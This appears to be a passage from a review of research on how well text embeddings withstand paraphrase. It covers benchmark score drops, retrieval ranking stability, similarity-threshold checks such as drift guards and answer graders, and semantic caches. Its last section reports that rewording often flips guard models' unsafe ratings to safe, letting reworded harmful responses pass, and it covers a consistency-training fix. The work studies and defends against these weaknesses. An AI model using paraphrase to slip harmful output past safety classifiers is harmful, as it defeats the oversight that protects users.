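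For paraphrasing alone, Frank and Afli report exact averages for only three models: all-mpnet-base-v2, Jina-Embeddings-v5-Small and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Together they lost 3.95 points, somewhat more than the 2.7 in PTEB, which used a different mix of datasets.

Paraphrasing also changed which model came out ahead on individual datasets. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the original ranking and the ranking after paraphrasing averaged 0.71 on the English datasets, so about one pair of models in seven swapped places. Two runs with different random seeds disagreed on only about one pair in forty, so chance differences between runs explain few of the swaps. Developers choosing a model for one task can therefore use a reworded test to find differences that the overall averages hide. As a minimum check, Frank and Afli recommend paraphrasing and either expansion or summarisation, with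 one dataset per task.

HTEB tested the effect of size on 14 models from three families, ranging from 80 million to 27 billion parameters. Larger models scored higher on both the original and the altered texts, but the gap between the two scores stayed near five points in most cases. Size helped mainly with translation. Magomere and colleagues had suggested that NV-Embed-v2's size makes it more robust to edited claims. HTEB's results offer little support for this on ordinary changes in wording and style, where NV-Embed-v2 lost 4.1 points and the much smaller all-MiniLM lost 3.7.

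All eleven losses for wording and style are between 3.3 and 4.7 points, a narrow range for models that differ so much in age, size and training. The models may all share the same weakness, or some rewordings may no longer fit the original answers. Such rewordings would lower every model's score by a similar amount, and improving the encoder would not recover those points.

### Why English scores fall further

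Scores dropped more on English data in both benchmarks. In HTEB, the average drop excluding the translation tests was 4.56 points on English datasets and 2.67 on multilingual ones. The four models tested on both dropped 4.37 and 2.31 points, so the difference doesn't come only from the choice of models.

Frank and Afli also had Gemma translate STS-B into German, so that both languages had the same sentence pairs. Over all eight transformations, the drop was 14.9 points in English and 10.2 in German. For multilingual models, it was 7.7 in English and 6.1 in German. Because Gemma was rewording its own translations in German, it may have changed them less than the English sentences, which people had written.

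Their proposed explanation is that English test items are closer to the texts on which developers trained and tuned their models, so the original English scores are a little too high. Memorisation of the test datasets seems unlikely to be the main cause. If it were, the drop should be largest where a model had trained on the same dataset, but it was 8.4 points where the records show such an overlap and 8.8 where they show none. However, the records list only known overlaps, and developers may also have tuned their models to English benchmarks without training on the test datasets themselves.

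### Whether the rewordings keep the meaning

PTEB had no human check of its English paraphrases. In each of eight other languages, people rated how similar 50 paraphrases were to their originals, and the average was 4.05 on a scale from 0 to 5. The averages ranged from 4.43 in Arabic to 3.34 in Hausa, where 13% of the paraphrases got a zero. French averaged 3.78, which is surprisingly low for such a common language.

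For HTEB, three people rated each of 100 English paraphrases for how well it reworded the text while preserving its meaning. The average rating was 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 1.07. Frank and Afli accepted any kind of rewriting whose average rating was above 3, so individual bad paraphrases can still enter the test. The ratings may also be imperfect, because some of the crowd workers appear to have used language models to write their answers.

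Frank and Afli checked more directly whether the test set's correct answers still hold after paraphrasing. They paraphrased both sentences in 50 STS-B pairs and had people rate the similarity of each pair before and after. The average rating hardly changed (2.36 before and 2.28 after, on a scale from 0 to 5), and the ratings of all but six pairs (12%) stayed within one point.

These figures need a comparison, since people also disagree about sentences that nobody has changed:

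| Ratings compared | Average difference | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased pairs and original pairs | 0.65 | 88% |
| Original pairs and official STS-B ratings | 0.79 | 82% |
| Paraphrased pairs and official STS-B ratings | 0.74 | 84% |

The new ratings are as close to the official ones for the paraphrased pairs as for the original pairs. In this small sample, paraphrasing therefore did not make the official STS ratings measurably less accurate.

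This doesn't settle the question for search, where only the query is reworded. In the published example, "A man is singing and playing a guitar" becomes a sentence about "someone" who is vocalising and strumming a guitar, and "A man is playing a guitar" becomes "Someone is strumming a guitar". Both paraphrases drop the man, so the similarity between the two sentences hardly changes. But a search with the reworded query would also return pictures of women, and the test would count the encoder's correct response as an error. The formal version of the first sentence also replaces the guitar with "a six-string instrument", which could be a banjo.

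Expansion adds details. In the same example, "A man is playing a guitar" becomes a paragraph that includes sunlight coming through a window and dust in the air. Raters gave expansions the highest average quality, 4.36, because they had to judge only whether the core meaning survived. An embedding can reasonably change when the text gains new details, so the drop for changes in length partly reflects added content as well as fragility.

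A small share of paraphrases that change the meaning could explain most of the drop in scores on Banking77, the English classification dataset in PTEB. The task is to sort messages from a bank's customers by what the customer wants, and the encoders got about 91% of the original messages right. If 6% of the paraphrases asked for something else, and the encoders correctly followed the new meaning, the score would fall by about 5.5 points, which is nearly all of the measured 5.8-point drop. Nobody has counted how many Banking77 paraphrases change the meaning.

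Frank and Afli argue that poor rewriting isn't the main cause of the score drops in HTEB. They compared the human quality ratings with the cosine shift of each text in one encoder, Jina-Embeddings-v5-Small. For most kinds of rewriting the correlation was only about −0.2, so even rewritings that people rated as faithful moved the vectors a lot. This only partly supports their view. The ratings came from three people who often disagreed, and that noise weakens any correlation. A large cosine shift also need not lower a score.

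Another of their experiments gives some reason for doubt. They repeated the English tests with the smaller Qwen3-8B in place of Gemma for the three encoders mentioned earlier. Language models had already rated the quality of both rewriters' work on STS-B:

| Rewriting | Quality rating, Gemma | Quality rating, Qwen3 | Score change, Gemma | Score change, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 4.64 | 4.73 | −3.95 | −2.32 |
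| Back-translation | 4.29 | 3.93 | −2.96 | −4.40 |
| Style change | 3.58 | 4.13 | −5.85 | −3.12 |
| Expansion | 4.84 | 4.71 | −3.90 | −2.73 |
| Summarisation | 4.14 | 4.57 | −6.36 | −1.32 |
| Expansion, then summarisation | 4.55 | 4.48 | −6.16 | −3.98 |
| Translation | 4.71 | 4.06 | −11.34 | −12.18 |
| Random languages | 4.88 | 4.57 | −16.53 | −16.84 |

In six of the eight rows, the rewriter with the higher rating caused the smaller drop. Both exceptions involve expansion, where Gemma made texts more than four times as long and Qwen3 about twice as long. Eight rows are too few to prove a connection, and Frank and Afli had no human ratings for Qwen3's texts. But the drop for paraphrasing alone changed from 3.95 to 2.32 points with the same encoders, so a substantial part of it depends on which rewriter produces the paraphrases.

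The same problem affects PTEB's choice of paraphraser. On STS-B, four of the five encoders lost the most performance when Gemma wrote the paraphrases. The researchers take this as evidence that a good test must change many words. But Gemma's paraphrases also had the lowest similarity ratings, so they may have changed more of the meaning too. Comparing drops only among paraphrases with the same human similarity rating would separate the effect of changed wording from that of changed meaning.

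### Models that trained on machine-written text

Frank and Afli warn that an encoder trained on a lot of text written by language models could look more robust than it is, while one trained only on human writing could look worse than it is. The developers of QZhou-Embedding, for example, used a language model to paraphrase much of their training data. A high score for such an encoder on PTEB or HTEB might reflect its fit to the style of language models, which wouldn't help people who type their own queries.

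HTEB's results don't show an obvious advantage of this kind. E5-Mistral, trained partly on examples generated by a language model, lost 4.0 points when wording and style changed. The older all-MiniLM, trained mostly on text written by people, lost 3.7. But the two models also differ in size and design, which could hide an advantage. To measure it, a developer would have to train the same encoder with and without machine-written text and test both versions on paraphrases written by people.

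### Changes in rankings

PTEB and HTEB compare average scores, which can stay the same while individual results change a great deal, because gains on some queries offset losses on others. An average can also hide how much a result depends on one wording. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that answers questions about the inside of a neural network by searching short descriptions of its parts. In one test, the tool had to find seven known components of the language model GPT-2 among 144 candidates. The paper reports that five of the seven were among the top 30 results. The average over eight wordings of the question was only 0.411, or about three of the seven, so some wordings must have worked much less well than the one behind the reported result.

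Tran and Rossetto compared the rankings that image-text models return before and after a query is edited. They took 190 queries from TRECVID, a yearly evaluation of video search, and used seven released models to search about a million still frames from web videos. They edited each query in three broad ways: small changes to spelling, case and punctuation; cuts that left only keywords or nouns; and rewording with synonyms or paraphrases. They measured instability as one minus the rank-biased overlap between the results for the original and edited queries.

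The baseline instability in Tran and Rossetto's statistical analysis was 0.568. Under the standard formula for rank-biased overlap, two lists with this instability share about 43% of their results at a typical depth. If the code divides the number of shared results by the number of distinct results in the two lists, the share is about 60%. Tran and Rossetto set the parameter $p$ to 0.99, which under the standard formula gives the first ten results only about 27% of the total weight. Most of the score therefore depends on results below the top ten, which many users never reach. But when Tran and Rossetto looked at the top ten separately, they still found substantial differences, with very low overlap for synonyms and paraphrases.

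The brittleness index ranks the models differently because it also depends on how far the query's vector moved. Suppose two models both have an instability of 0.5, but the first moves the query only half as far, relative to the usual distance between queries. The first model's brittleness is then higher by $\log 2=0.69$, although users of both models see equally large changes in rankings. This may explain why a multilingual model trained on the LAION-5B collection was more stable than most of the others but also remarkably brittle. Instability is more useful for choosing a search model, and brittleness for studying why rankings change.

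EVA02-L14, which uses the language model Llama-3-8B as its text encoder, was the most tolerant of paraphrases. Its image encoder and training also differ from those of the other six models, so this comparison can't show that the language model is responsible. The controlled experiments by Cheng and colleagues make that explanation more likely, because a frozen language model raised rank overlap with the same image-caption pairs.

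However, EVA02-L14 did poorly when Tran and Rossetto cut queries down to keywords or nouns. They count these cuts as edits that don't fundamentally change the meaning, but shortening "a man in a red hat" to "man hat" makes the query fit men in blue hats too, so an accurate encoder should return different pictures. The model may also have had less training on fragments than on sentences. Rank overlap alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

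Comparing FARE2-H14 with LAION-H14, another of the seven models, comes closer to a controlled comparison because FARE2-H14 is a version of LAION-H14 fine-tuned on small changes to characters. FARE2-H14 was among the most stable models for typos, case and punctuation, but it remained sensitive to paraphrases. In text search, CAPOT's training on altered queries similarly helped with typos but not with paraphrases. The seven models did not include ParaCLIP, which was trained on paraphrases.

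Tran and Rossetto measured how much the rankings changed but not whether they were correct, so EVA02-L14's greater stability doesn't guarantee that it finds more of the right videos. TRECVID publishes human judgements of which clips match its queries, and a repeat of the study could use them to compare accuracy on the original and reworded queries.

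## Audits of software checks that must tell rewording from changed meaning

A search engine needs only the order of the similarity scores. Other software makes a decision from the score itself. It embeds two texts and treats them as equivalent if their cosine similarity reaches a fixed threshold $t$:

$$\operatorname{sim}(\mathbf u,\mathbf v)\ge t$$

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) lists four examples. LlamaIndex and LangChain are toolkits for building applications on language models, and GPTCache is an open-source program that reuses a language model's earlier answers.

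| Software | What the check must decide | Lowest cosine it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Drift guard in a production system | Does a rewritten instruction still mean the same? | 0.60 |
| Answer grader in LlamaIndex | Is this answer correct? | 0.80 |
| Cache in the style of GPTCache | Can an old answer serve a new question? | 0.80 |
| Duplicate filter in LangChain | Is this document redundant? | 0.95 |

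With a fixed threshold, the absolute size of the scores matters. Adding a shared component to all embeddings, as in the earlier example of partial collapse, leaves every ranking unchanged but raises a cosine of 0.6 to 0.8. The cache would then accept a pair it used to reject.

### A guard that approved every rewrite

Frias tested the drift guard on 56 rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning and 15 that preserved it. The guard approved all 71. One of the 56 changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to an instruction to administer the drug. The two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9608.

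A stricter threshold would hardly have helped. The changed instructions scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and the faithful ones scored within that range, between 0.869 and 0.993. Even when Frias chose the threshold on the test data itself, balanced accuracy stayed below 0.58. Balanced accuracy averages the share of changed texts a check catches and the share of faithful texts it approves, so a check that approves everything scores 0.5.

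The results also depended on the kind of change. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random faithful rewrite scores higher than a random text with changed meaning. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every text with changed meaning scored higher than every faithful rewrite.

| Change | First test set | Separately written test set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
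| Different quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Missing constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The guard did much worse on obligations and quantities than on negation, the best-known weakness of embeddings. An edit to an obligation or quantity can be as small as one word or number. The test sets contain only five and ten faithful rewrites, so the exact values are uncertain.

Frias also ran the LlamaIndex and LangChain checks at their default thresholds, with several encoders. The answer grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers. When two documents disagreed, the duplicate filter dropped one of them 20% to 90% of the time, which would leave a reader with only one side. None of the four test suites that Frias inspected contained a pair with similar wording and opposite meaning, so the developers' own tests could not have revealed the problem.

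### Why natural test sets mislead

People usually change only a word or two when they reverse an instruction, but they replace most of the words when they restate it faithfully. Frias measured this with Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap with the original was about 0.72 for natural reversals and about 0.06 for full restatements.

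A test set written in this way therefore contains reversals worded much like the original and restatements worded very differently. When Frias compared these two groups, all nine encoder configurations scored far below chance. The AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and never above 0.040. The test can't distinguish an encoder that ignores meaning from one that responds to meaning but responds more to wording, so these scores don't show that embeddings can't represent a reversal.

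The natural test set still shows that the check will fail, whatever the reason, if users write reversals and restatements like these. Researchers have to separate the two effects to find out whether a different use of the same embeddings could work.

### Separating wording from meaning

Frias did this with a two-by-two design. Each original text has four variants, which either keep or change its meaning and use either similar or different words. These invented variants of the drug instruction show the idea:

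| | Similar words | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| **Same meaning** | Withhold the study drug from every participant who reports chest tightness | Anyone whose chest feels tight must not get the trial medication |
| **Opposite meaning** | Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness | Anyone whose chest feels tight must get the trial medication |

Comparing columns measures the effect of wording, and comparing rows within a column measures the effect of meaning. *PAWS* covers only the first column because its pairs share most of their words.

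The test covered two tasks, deciding whether two hypotheses are the same and deciding whether a rewrite keeps a constraint. Each task had ten originals, which gave 80 pairs in total, with ten in each cell. Frias tested nine configurations of seven encoders, varying the prefix or vector length for some of them.

All the encoders detected wording almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.975 and 1.000, but their scores for meaning ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The drift guard's own encoder, a version of nomic-embed-text with vectors cut to 256 dimensions, was near chance on both meaning tasks, at 0.535 and 0.440. The full vectors scored 0.490 and 0.550, so the cut wasn't the main cause of the poor results.

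Other encoders did much better. The two strongest, bge and mxbai, separated reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90 when both had the same high overlap with the original. With overlap matched in this way, a reversal moved the embedding more than a paraphrase did in 29 of 36 comparisons. Without matching, it moved the embedding less in all 180.

A single threshold can still fail with such an encoder. Suppose the paraphrase scores 0.96 and the reversal 0.93 when their wording is similar to the original, and 0.70 and 0.65 when it is different. The paraphrase scores higher in both cases, but a threshold low enough to accept both paraphrases also accepts the reversal at 0.93. In Frias's data, the best thresholds for similar and different wording were typically 0.26 apart. At five thresholds taken from real software and vendors' advice, balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.700 and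 had a median of 0.525.

With ten pairs per cell, most individual results are statistically compatible with chance, so the pattern across encoders is more reliable than any one encoder's rank. One language model wrote the pairs in a single style of short software and clinical instructions, and one annotator labelled them. Frias is the only author, and the audit covers only one deployed system from end to end.

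### Three repairs that failed

Frias then tried three repairs. The first replaced the guard's encoder with mxbai. The second added a logistic regression on cosine similarity and Jaccard overlap to correct for word overlap. The third replaced the check with an entailment model, which reads both texts together and judges whether one follows from the other. Frias fitted the first two on the two-by-two data and tested all three on the drift guard's two test sets. A score of 0.5 is chance in every row.

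| Repair | First test set | Separately written test set |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger encoder | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Correction for word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Entailment model | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Frias had predicted that the overlap correction would reach 0.70 on the separately written texts. The correction fell short, apparently because writing habits differed between the sets. Faithful rewrites overlapped with the original by 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and by 0.06 to 0.79 in the second. A developer who tested the correction only on the first set would have released a check that did little better than chance on the second.

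The evidence against the entailment model is weaker. Its 95% confidence interval on the second set runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the model could be moderately useful. The separate writer was also a language model in a fresh session, so texts by people may differ even more.

These results rule out some post-hoc corrections and leave others open. Any formula that turns higher cosines into higher scores keeps the pairs in the same order, so it can't separate a reversal from a paraphrase that scores lower. One system that Frias inspected used such a formula without its developers apparently noticing. It mapped finished embeddings into hyperbolic space, a curved geometry, and ranked them by distance there. For embeddings of length 1 and a curvature setting $c>0$, that distance is

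$$d=\frac{1}{\sqrt c}\operatorname{arcosh}\!\left(1+\tfrac12\sinh^2(2\sqrt c)\,\|\mathbf u-\mathbf v\|^2\right)$$

The mapping depends on the texts only through $\|\mathbf u-\mathbf v\|^2$, which equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so it produces the same ranking as cosine similarity.

A correction that changes the vectors, such as a projection or a learned matrix, can change the order, but Frias didn't test one. It would be most likely to work with encoders such as bge, whose cosines already reflect some of the distinction. It might also work with the guard's encoder, because chance-level results from cosine don't prove that the vectors lack the information. It would need testing on texts from several other writers, because the overlap correction shows how easily a correction can fit one writer's habits.

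### Wrong answers from semantic caches

A semantic cache stores questions asked of a language model together with the answers. If a new question is close enough to a stored one, the cache returns the old answer without running the model. In an example from *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025), "What is the capital of Canada?" can reuse the stored answer to "Which city is Canada's capital?" A false match gives the user the answer to a different question.

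Several teams have measured how often a match, or cache hit, is valid. *TweakLLM* (2025) used the Quora question pairs, and Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, used three collections of prompts from the *vCache* project. Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, simulated caches on three other collections and had a language model judge a sample of the hits:

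| Study | Texts | Threshold | Valid hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TweakLLM* | Quora question pairs | 0.70 | about 90% |
| Zhang, Yao and colleagues | Classification prompts | 0.90 | 53.3% |
| | Chat prompts | 0.90 | 15.8% |
| | Search queries | 0.90 | 14.2% |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | MOSS instructions | 0.55 | 24.7–27.0% |
| | Chat prompts | 0.55 | 3.1–3.9% |
| | Quora questions | 0.55 | 2.1–3.1% |

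The two Quora results differ so much partly because of the thresholds, and probably also because of which questions are compared. Many of the prepared Quora pairs are real duplicates, but a running cache compares a new question with everything it has stored, and the closest match may only be on the same subject.

The threshold of 0.55 is also looser than the usual defaults, but a stricter one would not have solved the problem for chat prompts. In the closest tenth of the chat-prompt matches, which had a median cosine of 0.95, the judge accepted only 8.9%. Kulkarni and colleagues found that many long prompts shared a template and differed only in the text inserted into it. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) reports an extreme case in which every answer GPTCache reused for a set of synthetic prompts with a shared structure was wrong.

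The true share of valid hits may be higher than Kulkarni and colleagues report. They removed exact repeats, the easiest valid hits. Their judge was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with strict instructions, and they didn't compare its judgments with human ones. Zhang, Yao and colleagues ran their encoders without the instruction prefix that some encoders are meant to receive, which may have lowered their figures too.

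A threshold chosen for one encoder can be meaningless for another. Kulkarni and colleagues first used MiniLM, for which random pairs of queries have a cosine near 0. With gte-base, random pairs average 0.69 to 0.76, so a threshold of 0.55 accepted every query and gave the cache a hit rate of 100%. An operator who didn't read the answers would think the cache was working very well.

Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, compared nine encoders on 74,265 sentence pairs. They computed precision, the share of hits that are valid, at every possible hit rate and averaged the results. Only 45% of the queries had a valid match, so a perfect system would score about 0.81. The encoders scored between 0.35 and 0.45. Redis, which sells a semantic cache and employs most of the team, had trained the best encoder for this purpose. None of ten rerankers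 improved on that encoder. The measure is somewhat harsh, because it accepts only the labelled partner of each query, even if another stored question would have been an equally good match.

*vCache* replaces the single threshold with a separate one for each stored question. From earlier matches to that question, it estimates the probability $p$ that the stored answer is right at a given similarity. If the operator allows an error rate of $\delta$, the cache must run the language model with a probability of at least

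$$\frac{(1-\delta)-p}{1-p}$$

For example, with $p=0.8$ and $\delta=0.05$, it runs the model 75% of the time and reuses a stored answer the other 25%. A fifth of the reused answers are wrong, so the overall error rate is 5%. The guarantee therefore applies only to the overall error rate, and the rate among reused answers can be much higher.

Schroeder and colleagues report that *vCache* stayed within its error limits on all their datasets and reached up to 12.5 times the hit rate of the methods they compared it with. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a separate implementation, which answered only 6% to 26% of queries from the cache at error limits of 1% to 5%. Between 62% and 92% of the reused answers were wrong. These errors didn't break the guarantee, because it counts the language model's own answer as correct, and the model in that test was wrong most of the time.

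A language model could instead read both questions before the cache returns an answer. But *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) points out that this adds a model call to many requests, which removes much of the speed advantage of caching. Frias also suggests using a language model as a judge in drift guards, but only for the kinds of change it has been shown to catch.

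### Paraphrases and safety classifiers

Safety classifiers, also called guard models, have a similar problem, although they do not compare embeddings. They estimate the probability that a chatbot's response is safe. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six of them on responses written and paraphrased by a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B. They counted a flip when at least one paraphrase moved the estimated probability across 0.5.

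Rewording flipped fewer than 1% of the ratings that were confidently safe (a probability of being safe of at least 0.75), but between 36% and 75% of those that were confidently unsafe (at most 0.25), depending on the classifier. Flips from unsafe to safe are more dangerous because a reworded harmful response would pass the filter. However, percentages such as exactly 50 and 75 suggest that some classifiers had confidently rated only a few responses unsafe.

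Pinneri and Louizos then trained the classifiers with a consistency loss. If a classifier gives $n$ paraphrases the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the loss is

$$\frac1n\bigl(|p_1-\hat p|+|p_2-\hat p|+\dots+|p_n-\hat p|\bigr)$$

The target $\hat p$ comes from the classifier's own outputs, so the training needs no human labels, but this makes the choice of target important. When the target was the average, flips became rare, but the classifiers drifted towards rating everything safe and lost accuracy. Some no longer rated any response confidently unsafe, which resembles the collapse of an encoder that gives all texts the same vector.

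Pinneri and Louizos therefore used a more cautious target. It is the 25th percentile of the paraphrases' scores if a few score much safer than the rest, the 75th if a few score much less safe, and the 40th otherwise. Each flip rate below is the equally weighted average of the rates for responses first rated safe, ambiguous and unsafe. Accuracy is measured on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels.

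| Classifier | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

After training, the flip rate fell for every classifier, and accuracy rose for all but one. ShieldGemma 2B had the lowest flip rate but was still wrong about half the time.

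The gains carried over only partly to new styles, such as legal language and pirate talk. Flips among responses first rated unsafe fell for all six classifiers, but flips among those first rated safe rose for three, from 18.9% to 26.9% in the case of Granite Guardian 8B. Pinneri and Louizos nevertheless describe the improvement as general.

Some of the flips may have been correct. The same Qwen model that wrote the paraphrases also checked whether they kept the meaning. On STS-B, only 64% of the pairs it accepted had a human similarity rating of at least 4 out of 5. One published paraphrase turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which still allows authorised people in. Before training, LLaMA Guard 8B gave the two sentences safety scores of 0.21 and 0.90. After training, the scores were 0.12 and 0.44, so the model rated both unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos didn't test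 whether the trained classifiers still notice a small edit that makes a safe response harmful.
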